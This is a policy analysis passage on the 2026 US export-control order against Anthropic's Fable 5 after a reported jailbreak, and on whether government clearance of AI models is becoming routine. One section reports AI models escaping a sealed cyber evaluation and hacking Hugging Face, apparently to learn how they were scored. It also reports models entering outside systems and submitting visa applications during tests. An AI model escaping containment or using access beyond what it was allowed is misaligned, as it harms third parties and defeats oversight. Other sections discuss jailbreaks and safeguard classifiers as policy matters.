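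The argument therefore supports a short suspension with an early review. Anthropic said on the first night that it had found the same level of ability in other models, and an independent laboratory could probably have checked this within days. The controls lasted 18 days, and the letter set no review date.

Hoefer's point about irreversibility is also weaker here than for an open-weight model, because Anthropic could still cut off access. Anthropic could not undo an attack that had already happened, or the use of Fable 5's answers to train another model. These dangers are real, but they grow with each day of access, so a few days' delay would not have put the model permanently out of reach.

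The two sides dispute whether the government tried a milder measure first. In the administration's version, reported in Tom's Hardware's *Trump adviser David Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix Fable 5 jailbreak*, officials asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to repair the safeguards or withdraw the model, and he declined. A person familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the order would never have happened if Anthropic had taken the finding seriously. Anthropic says it received only verbal evidence. Both accounts may be true. A company can do little to repair safeguards if it can't see the evidence, but Anthropic could still have offered to pause Fable 5 for a weekend while someone checked the finding.

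Some critics doubted that security was the motive. Earlier that year, the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to allow certain military and surveillance uses of its models. Senator Mark Warner accepted that some models might warrant export restrictions but questioned whether objective security concerns motivated this order. The dispute is a reason to ask for evidence of the danger, as with Anthropic's own warnings about Mythos Preview, but it does not show that the danger was invented.

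### Could any deployed model pass?

Anthropic objected that, if one narrow jailbreak justified a recall, the same standard would "essentially halt all new model deployments" across the industry. The claim is self-interested but probably correct. Suppose that safeguards stop 99.9% of attempts to get round them, and that attempts succeed or fail independently. The chance that 5,000 attempts all fail is

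$$0.999^{5000} \approx 0.7\%.$$

Testers had spent thousands of hours on Fable 5 before its launch, so 5,000 attempts is not excessive. A regulator also learns very little from a standard that almost every model fails. If testers would find a narrow jailbreak in every dangerous model and in 95% of safe ones, finding one should raise her estimate of the probability that a particular model is dangerous from 10% to only 10.5%.

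But the government's supporters can fairly reply that Anthropic itself had made safeguards the condition for releasing a model as capable as Mythos Preview, and sold Fable 5 only because it believed it had met that condition. A serious jailbreak of Fable 5 would also expose more than a jailbreak of GPT-5.5 does, because it would give access to the abilities of Mythos 5, which Anthropic says can find and exploit flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts.

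An administration official drew a similar line, telling Axios that other models were not national security threats because they did not surpass the bar Mythos had set. On this view, GPT-5.5 could stay on sale despite its jailbreaks. But the standard would still block every public release above the bar, because each of those models will also have some narrow jailbreak. To be workable, the standard would have to apply only when a jailbreak exposes the abilities that put the model above the bar. According to Anthropic and Moussouris, the jailbreak Amazon found did not expose those abilities.

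Anthropic bears some responsibility for the confusion. It had said at launch that no safeguards were perfect and that someone would probably find a universal jailbreak eventually, but it had never defined how good the safeguards needed to be, so both sides could claim to be applying its original condition. The Decoder's *US government forces Anthropic to disable Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* noted the irony of Anthropic having to argue that other models could do the same things after it had spent months stressing how far ahead its own model was.

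The government never openly chose between the two rules Hoefer describes. It can restrict a model only if it adds materially to what an adversary could already do, which is a test of marginal risk, or it can restrict any model with a sensitive ability. The second rule is easier to administer because officials don't need to know what every other model can do. Hoefer expects agencies to favour it for that reason, whether or not it is the better rule.

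After the episode, Anthropic began drafting a scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The last column below applies the scale's four criteria to Amazon's finding, based on what Anthropic and Moussouris reported.

| Criterion | What raises the score | Amazon's jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | The user can do things that existing tools cannot | Low, since other models did the same |
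| Breadth | One technique works for many kinds of attack | Apparently low |
| Ease of weaponisation | It works quickly and with little skill | Low, since people had to do several steps by hand |
| Discoverability | Others can easily find the technique | Probably high, since Amazon reported it within three days of launch |

A scale like this would have given Anthropic and the government something specific to argue about that Friday. Under its first criterion, a given jailbreak scores lower as rival models improve, so the baseline moves, as it does in NTIA's approach to open models. The draft also does not say what score would justify a government order, and the companies writing it make some of the models it would judge.

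### The repair and the terms of withdrawal

Before the government lifted the controls, Anthropic trained a new classifier to recognise the technique in Amazon's report. According to Anthropic, the classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, and blocked requests go to the less capable Opus 4.8. Moussouris had predicted that any such fix would make the model worse for defenders. Anthropic acknowledged that the classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding.

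The repaired model would also fail a standard that allowed no jailbreaks. If the classifier stopped 99% of independent attempts, someone who tried the technique 300 times would succeed about three times on average and have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. Anthropic says the few answers that get through are not detailed enough to help an attacker. The government accepted some residual risk when it allowed Fable 5 back, but it never said how much.

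It is also unclear which condition Anthropic had met. Sacks had said the government wanted to lift the restriction once the company fixed the jailbreak. Another official had told Axios that the models must stay locked down until the government strengthened its own security, which no change to Fable 5 could achieve. On 26 June Lutnick cited "appropriate safeguards" and Anthropic's commitment to work with the government on standards and releases. When the controls ended, he wrote on X that the two sides had worked to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*).

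On 18 June, four House members from both parties wrote to the Commerce Department about the order. Their *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Rep. Liccardo's office, 2026) contains twelve questions, including what criteria the department would use to rescind the order, whether other models had the same ability, and who would decide. They requested answers by 26 June. The department does not appear to have published any criteria before it withdrew the order.

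Anthropic promised the government earlier access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, staff to work alongside official testers, and prompt warning of significant jailbreaks. It still wanted Congress to write such duties into law and apply them equally to every frontier developer. The company objected to the evidence and procedure behind the June letter, but days earlier Amodei had argued that the government should have the power to block a model if outside assessment found its risks unacceptable, with protection against political favouritism.

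Kessler preferred to keep the procedure flexible. He told the committee that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security", though he expected further rules on releasing frontier models. For now, he pointed developers to the voluntary framework in the June executive order, and added that they now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow it.

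## Whether government clearance of AI models has become routine

The June order affected one company and lasted 18 days. It could be a single emergency measure or the start of a licensing system that Congress never voted for. The record up to early December 2026 gives some evidence for each.

### A test for normalisation

Clearance here means any arrangement in which officials examine a powerful model, or approve its users, before the public can have it. It is becoming normal to the extent that:

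1. officials do it repeatedly;
2. it reaches more companies;
3. it lasts longer;
4. officials offer less justification for it;
5. companies expect it although no law requires it.

The fourth sign is easy to misread because, under the break-even formula, a light restriction needs less evidence than a heavy one. Officials have lowered their standard if they impose the same burden on weaker evidence than before, but not necessarily if they ask for a short preview on weak evidence.

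Routine government clearance is not always bad. Meat inspection is routine, and few people object to that, but inspectors work under published rules and companies can challenge their decisions. The worry is that clearance of AI models will become routine without published rules or a way to challenge decisions.

### Releases after June

On 26 June, the day the government let approved institutions back onto Mythos 5, OpenAI announced its GPT-5.6 models but did not offer them to the public. Gorge News Center's *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026) reports that the Trump administration had approved roughly 20 customers for the most capable version, Sol. *US Govt Requests OpenAI To Limit GPT-5.6 Rollout To Approved Partners* reports second-hand that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in an internal memo that officials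 would be "approving access customer by customer". OpenAI expected wider availability within weeks.

OpenAI limited the release of Sol at the government's request, before officials had finished designing the review process that Trump's executive order of 2 June called for. The government does not appear to have published any finding about Sol, even a disputed one like the Fable 5 jailbreak. OpenAI said that Sol did not cross the company's own risk threshold, but also that it was phasing the release partly because it was uncertain what Sol could do in combination with other tools. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how long OpenAI would have waited if the government had not asked.

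Altman objected to "the government picking the customers", not to extensive safety testing, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI defers public roll-out of GPT‑5.6 as US seeks early access*. A list of approved customers goes further than testing whether a model is dangerous, because it also lets officials decide which businesses get a new tool before their competitors. Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman who has co-written an AI bill, complained that appointees were making that choice with "No law. No process. No oversight."

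The White House completed the review framework by its deadline of 1 August. An official confirmed this two days later but did not describe its contents, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Constantin (2026) reports in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the framework is unclassified but unpublished, and that its benchmarks and thresholds are classified. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft.

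At least two more models then went to the government before their general release. Altman confirmed that officials had reviewed GPT-6 Astra. The review was not mandatory, but "we of course did it", he said (NDTV Profit, *OpenAI Astra*). On 30 September Google limited its new Gemini 4 Argon to a vetted group of cybersecurity experts. The government's early access to the model was voluntary, according to Arab News' *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns*. Google gave no date for a wider release. Digital Trends' *Gemini 4 Argon is Google’s most ambitious AI model yet* says it will come only after testing by US agencies and selected partners.

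These are the reviews that companies chose to mention. Because the framework is secret, outsiders cannot count the models that officials have reviewed or those that developers released without asking.

### Self-policing, with export controls in reserve

On 29 September Trump and six technology companies signed an accord on what he calls super intelligence. It is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Companies police themselves under the accord, so it is not a form of clearance. However, Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering turning it into binding regulation.

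In October Trump set up a task force called the Super Intelligence Force. In its first directive, it told AI companies to report and immediately remedy rogue behaviour by their models. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) calls this a rare effort by the administration to exert more power over the companies. The task force adopted its charter on 15 October, which gave it 120 days, until 12 February 2027, to settle how the government should handle AI. It discussed no new laws or rules at its first official meeting, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

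One of its vice chairs, the Pentagon's technology chief Emil Michael, handles the government's relations with AI companies. When an interviewer asked him the day after that meeting whether export controls were an appropriate way to keep companies in line, he said they were and cited earlier limits on exporting encryption as a precedent. Stan (2026), in *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line*, also reports Michael's account that Anthropic was under controls in June within two hours of refusing to pull back a jailbroken model.

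A month earlier Michael had opposed regulating AI before release, preferring to enforce existing laws when products cause problems (BOL News' *Pentagon’s Emil Michael urges Trump administration to reject government stakes*). The June order intervened before any harm was proven, so the two positions are consistent only if he objects to general rules but not to official discretion, which is harder for companies to plan for.

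On 3 December officials met the accord's signatories and set dates. CNA (2026) lists them from a White House statement:

| Date | What the companies agreed to |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team, hire an external auditor to monitor model safety, and announce a process for internal controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance |

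The internal controls are meant to keep models from accessing computer systems in unexpected ways. None of the commitments limits how much risk may remain, and the last commitment is only an aim. The commitments are still more specific than the accord was in September, and by February outsiders should be able to check whether each company has named an auditor.

### The government's own testers

A clearance system needs people who can examine models. In the United States this is the job of the Commerce Department's testing centre, which the administration has renamed from CAISI to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) describes a struggling centre with a budget of \$10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. The government hired a director in April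 and fired him within days, and his replacement resigned after a few months. By August, weeks after the centre and AISI had published their joint tests of Kimi K3, members of Congress were asking why the centre had stopped publishing.

Two former officials also told the Associated Press that the administration had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. Some critics fear that political staff will soften or bury findings, while others think that closeness to the president could bring the centre more money and influence. Both could happen, but the centre's opinion is useful mostly because of its reputation for independence. In June the only account of its view of Fable 5 came from Anthropic, and under the new arrangement the public is even less likely to hear from the testers directly.

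Scott Kupor, another vice chair of the task force, has said the government is not "just going to sit around" waiting for companies' assurances, and he wants it to be able to verify what outside auditors find (MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*). The centre's budget is so small that it could do this for only a few models.

### What the record supports

| Sign | Evidence that clearance is becoming normal | Evidence that it is not |
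|---|---|---|
| Repetition | GPT-5.6, Astra and Argon followed Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | No second compulsory order appears to have followed |
| More companies | OpenAI and Google, and Anthropic has promised earlier access | Smaller and open-source developers are mostly outside the process |
| Longer duration | Previews of up to 30 days, against 18 days of controls | A preview delays a new model, while the June order took one from people already using it |
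| Less justification | No published finding about GPT-5.6 | OpenAI agreed to the delay and gave reasons of its own |
| Expectation without a law | Altman's "of course", and Michael's readiness to use export controls | Several members of Congress want a law to settle the matter |

Government review before release has therefore become close to normal for three leading developers. Compulsory withdrawal has not, but the two are connected. Mondaq's law firm commentary *License To Model* (2026) describes a "voluntary" framework backed by the threat of immediate export controls. A developer deciding whether to skip the review has to consider what happened to Anthropic, and that one example may be enough to make the other companies cooperate. Officials could then gain influence over releases for years without issuing another order. The number of orders is thus a poor measure of how routine clearance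 has become, and the fifth sign is probably the most informative.

The evidence is only a few months old and comes from a handful of releases. If the next dozen frontier models reach the public without officials choosing any customers, the GPT-5.6 release will look like it was improvised during a chaotic month.

### Breaches before release

While officials were designing a review of releases, the worst publicly known incidents happened inside the companies. In July, two OpenAI models, one of them unreleased, broke out of a sealed environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and hacked into Hugging Face's servers. METR investigated and reported that about 700 of some 1,200 copies took part, apparently mostly to learn how the evaluation scored them. At the end of the month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had entered three outside organisations' systems during misconfigured tests dating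 back to April. The task force's first case, in October, involved an Anthropic model that had submitted visa applications during testing.

The reported harm was mostly unauthorised access to other people's computers, and the time and money spent dealing with it. Such access would be a crime if a person did it on purpose, but the harm is far below the 50 deaths or \$1 billion in California's definition of a catastrophic risk. Before July, the evidence that a model might escape a test and attack outsiders was mainly arguments and laboratory demonstrations. The incidents added real cases with victims, which moved this danger from the bottom of the evidence ranking to the top.

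The attack on Hugging Face supports earlier precaution, but not longer reviews before release. No member of the public had misused the models, and a threshold that applies when a model goes on sale could not have stopped an unreleased one from attacking. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards during development only for models rated Critical, and OpenAI did not give any model that rating until September.

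Review before release might even add to this danger. Suppose that each month of intensive cyber testing carries a 2% chance of an escape, and that a company tests a model for six months. The chance of at least one escape is

$$1-0.98^6 \approx 11\%.$$

If a government review adds a seventh month of the same testing, the risk of a laboratory accident rises to 13%. If better containment instead halves the monthly risk, six months of testing carry a risk of about 6%. Sunstein's objection to the strong precautionary principle applies here because a precaution against misuse by customers can increase the risk of an accident in the laboratory. A regulator who demands dangerous tests should also require the company to isolate them properly.

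Michael doubted that any regulation would have stopped the attack on Hugging Face. He has a point, because OpenAI thought its test environment was sealed and would have believed it already complied with a rule requiring that. An outside engineer assigned to look for a way out might have found the gap. An inspector would do that work during development, months before any decision about release.

The task force's reporting duty is better targeted than the release framework because it covers models under test. Michael is to build a system that warns the government early of breaches and jailbreaks. But Michael has also praised how quickly the government punished a company over a jailbreak, which gives companies a reason not to look very hard for the next one. Aviation has long faced the same problem. American pilots who promptly report their own unintentional violations can usually avoid a penalty,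 because regulators learn more from the reports than they would gain from the fines. An AI reporting system could similarly protect companies that report a flaw within days and fix it, and reserve penalties for companies that conceal flaws.

### The dispute over licensing

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objects that the executive can take a model off the market without publishing reasons or criteria, setting a threshold or allowing an appeal. It argues that a president could use this power against a company whose product he considers "too woke". It also sees Michael's remarks as a way to force companies into agreements that are voluntary only in name.

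Cato's claim that no specific statute binds the executive is slightly exaggerated, since the June letter relied on the Export Control Reform Act and one of Anthropic's customers did go to court. But that Act exempts most decisions under it from the ordinary law on judicial review of agencies. A challenger has to argue that officials exceeded their powers or violated the Constitution, not just that they weighed the evidence badly. The main complaint about the June order concerned the evidence, so Cato is right on the most important point.

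Dean Ball advised the White House on technology in 2025 and joined OpenAI in June 2026 (Page, 2026, *Two Drinks with. . . The Trump Adviser Headed to OpenAI*). He opposes licensing but wants outsiders to verify developers' safety claims. In 2025 he proposed that the government authorise and oversee private bodies that would certify developers who opted in. Certified developers would get some protection from lawsuits over their customers' misuse. This would bring in technical skill that the government lacks, without letting officials choose developers' customers. But a body that depends on developers for its income has a reason to be lenient, and a careless developer might not opt in. The Associated Press notes that Anthropic and OpenAI now promote outside evaluators, but that these evaluators work on the companies' terms, since the companies can limit their access or stop using them.

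Supporters of statutory licensing think a public authority should make the decision under a law that applies to everyone. In 2023, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed that an independent body license developers of advanced models, and Altman suggested a licensing agency to the Senate. The case for licensing resembles Newman and colleagues' complaint that companies judge their own thresholds. The events of 2026 strengthen that case. If officials are going to influence releases anyway, a statute at least requires them to state their criteria and lets a refused company take them to court.

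The case against routine clearance is partly practical. If 50 models a year needed a 30-day review, about four would be under review at any time, and the centre's whole budget would come to \$200,000 per model. With so few resources, an authority would probably delay or approve models because it did not understand them. Review would also cut into a developer's lead. If open models are four months behind closed ones, a 30-day delay uses up about a quarter of the time in which a closed model has no open equivalent.

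Other critics are more concerned about who has seen the rules. In September, more than 25 organisations from the left and right, led by Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology, asked the White House to publish the framework. Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the administration had previewed the framework with selected companies and largely left out smaller and open-source developers. The coalition argues that this entrenches the largest laboratories.

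Many small developers are far from the frontier, so the advantage may be modest for now. But leaving out open-source developers is odd on safety grounds, because nobody can recall open weights once they are released. A review before release is therefore most valuable for the developers who were least likely to be included.

### Bills in Congress

By mid-October Congress had several proposals for a federal AI law but had passed none. Senate negotiators were working on a bill that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws (Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Hawley and Blumenthal were pressing for a vote on their own bill, according to Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*.

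Anthropic's draft is the most detailed on the question of who may stop a model. As CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* describes it, relaying Politico, the process would have four steps:

1. Independent evaluators, registered with the Commerce Department, periodically examine the company and its frontier models. The company may pay them, provided the payment does not depend on the result.
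2. If they find an imminent risk of a listed kind, they tell the department within 72 hours of finishing their assessment.
3. The department asks a federal court in Washington to halt the model.
4. A judge may order the halt if the model poses a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than \$1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people.

Under the draft, the risk must come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evades its developer's control. No other department could suspend a model. On the public evidence, the June order would have easily failed this test, since nobody has shown that Amazon's jailbreak put lives or a billion dollars at imminent risk. That is presumably part of why the draft appeals to Anthropic. Its figures are close to those in California's SB 53. Like SB 53, it sets a threshold for the severity of the harm but not for its probability,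 so a judge would have to decide whether a 1% chance of 1,000 deaths next month counts as an imminent risk.

Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the proposal "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a competing House bill. The proposal would override certain state laws, including California's. Anthropic wrote in June that states should keep their full authority unless there was a strong federal law, so its position is consistent only if the proposal is strong.

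### How two earlier regimes loosened

The United States has restricted two other technologies because of fears that went beyond the evidence. It later relaxed both sets of rules, for different reasons, although emergency restrictions have a reputation for lasting longer than the emergencies that prompted them.

The first technology was recombinant DNA, made by joining genetic material from different organisms. In 1974 a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked colleagues to postpone certain experiments, including some that would put genes from tumour viruses into bacteria. About 140 people, mostly scientists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 and agreed that most of the work could resume under containment that matched its estimated danger. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued guidelines in 1976 with four levels of physical containment and a list of forbidden experiments.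 The guidelines were mandatory for laboratories that took NIH money, and companies followed them voluntarily. Congress considered bills to extend them to everyone but passed none.

By the five signs, this regime soon became thoroughly normal, and even researchers who were not legally bound by it complied. NIH still loosened it, largely because of new evidence. Specialists who met in 1977 concluded that the weakened laboratory strain of bacteria was very unlikely to cause an epidemic. Researchers then did one of the feared experiments under the strictest containment. They put DNA from a mouse tumour virus into the bacteria, exposed mice to them, and found that the bacteria were far less infectious than the virus itself. NIH relaxed the guidelines at the end of 1978 and several times afterwards. By the early 1980s, most experiments needed no advance approval.

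NIH could do this because its rules were public and an advisory committee regularly considered changes to them. A biologist who thought a rule was too strict could read it, work out what evidence would count against it, and propose an amendment.

Encryption followed a different course. In the early 1990s the government treated strong encryption software as a munition. Companies could easily export only weak versions, typically with keys of 40 bits, which an eavesdropper could break by trying every key. In 1998 the digital rights group EFF built a machine that tested about 90 billion keys a second and used it to break a 56-bit key in under three days. At that speed, trying every 40-bit key would take

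$$\frac{2^{40}}{9\times10^{10}} \approx 12\ \text{seconds}.$$

The limit on key length had become too low to keep customers secure, much as a fixed compute threshold becomes outdated. Foreign companies were also selling stronger products. A 1999 survey counted 805 foreign encryption products from 35 countries. American firms were losing sales, and determined foreign buyers could still get strong encryption elsewhere. Industry lobbied against the controls, and members of Congress from both parties backed bills to end them. In May 1999, a federal appeals court held that restrictions on publishing encryption source code violated free speech, though it later agreed to rehear the case. In January 2000, the government let companies export retail products with keys of any length after a single technical review.

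| | Recombinant DNA | Encryption |
|---|---|---|
| Who could read the reasons | Anyone | Largely officials with security clearances |
| What loosened the rules | Experiments and expert review | Foreign products, lost sales, lawsuits and pressure from Congress |
| Time from first rules to major relaxation | About two and a half years | Most of a decade |
| What remains | Guidelines for laboratories with NIH funding | Classification and reporting duties for some exports |

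Neither regime disappeared, so the fear of permanence is partly justified, but both shrank to something most people in the field could accept. The encryption controls also did damage after they were relaxed. In 2015, researchers found that many websites still accepted the old export-grade keys and that attackers could trick modern browsers into using them.

The clearance of AI models looks more like encryption, a comparison Michael also drew, because it depends on export law and classified thresholds. If the resemblance holds, foreign competition will do more to loosen it than evidence of safety, and perhaps sooner, since open models, many of them Chinese, are only months behind the frontier. AI is harder than either precedent in one respect. The mouse experiment stayed valid, so NIH could relax a rule and leave it relaxed, but a clean test of GPT-5.6 is little evidence that Astra is safe.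 Each hold on a model may be short, but there is a new reason to examine the next one every few months, so the process could easily become permanent.

### Expiry dates, criteria, reviews and appeals

A sunset clause ends a measure on a set date unless someone renews it. Officials then have to act, and preferably give reasons, to keep a restriction in force, rather than extending it by doing nothing. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes such a clause in a House draft by Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte, though that clause would limit a federal ban on state laws, not a restriction on models.

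A 14-day sunset would have ended the June order on 26 June, only four days before it actually ended. Its main benefit would have been to make the Commerce Department either explain a renewal or let the order lapse. Sunsets fail when renewal becomes a formality. The law behind American export controls expired in 1994 and again in 2001, and each time the president kept the regulations in force by declaring a national emergency. The controls rested on the second emergency until Congress passed the 2018 Act. A sunset therefore works better if renewal requires a new finding and officials cannot use another power when the first one lapses.

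Published criteria state what officials must show before they restrict a model. The White House has a fair reason to keep its test questions secret, but not to hide the rest. It could publish the kinds of ability that concern it, whether it compares a model with what rivals already offer, how long each step takes and who decides, all without revealing the questions. Examination boards similarly publish a syllabus but keep the exam questions secret.

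A review date requires officials to look at a measure again, but the measure continues unless they change it. A review date is weaker than a sunset clause and suits restrictions that would be dangerous to drop by accident, such as safeguards on a model that can help make pathogens. Some reviews should follow an event, such as the release of an equally capable open-weight model, rather than a fixed date.

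An appeal lets someone other than the original decision-maker examine the evidence. It can be held in private, since courts already hear classified evidence in closed session and a company's lawyers can obtain clearance to see it. If such a hearing had existed in June, Anthropic could have seen the Amazon finding, which it says officials described only verbally, and an independent judge could have asked for a test of what the jailbreak exposed.

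Anthropic's draft bill would have a judge review a restriction before it takes effect, which protects companies but takes time. In the earlier example, the official on a Friday evening thought there was a 20% chance that the jailbreak was serious, in which case each day of public access would do ten times as much harm as a day's shutdown. If he has to wait three days for a judge, the expected net loss is $3\times(0.2\times10-1)=3$, measured in days of shutdown. If he acts at once and tests over the weekend lower the probability to 5%, but without a review the order stays in force for another 15 days, the net loss is $15\times(1-0.05\times10)=7.5$. On these figures, the loss from the missing review is more than twice the loss from waiting for a judge, and an immediate order with a hearing on the third day avoids both.

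The administration could adopt such a procedure by itself, as it did the August framework, but it could also abandon the procedure as soon as it became inconvenient. A statute would be much harder to set aside.
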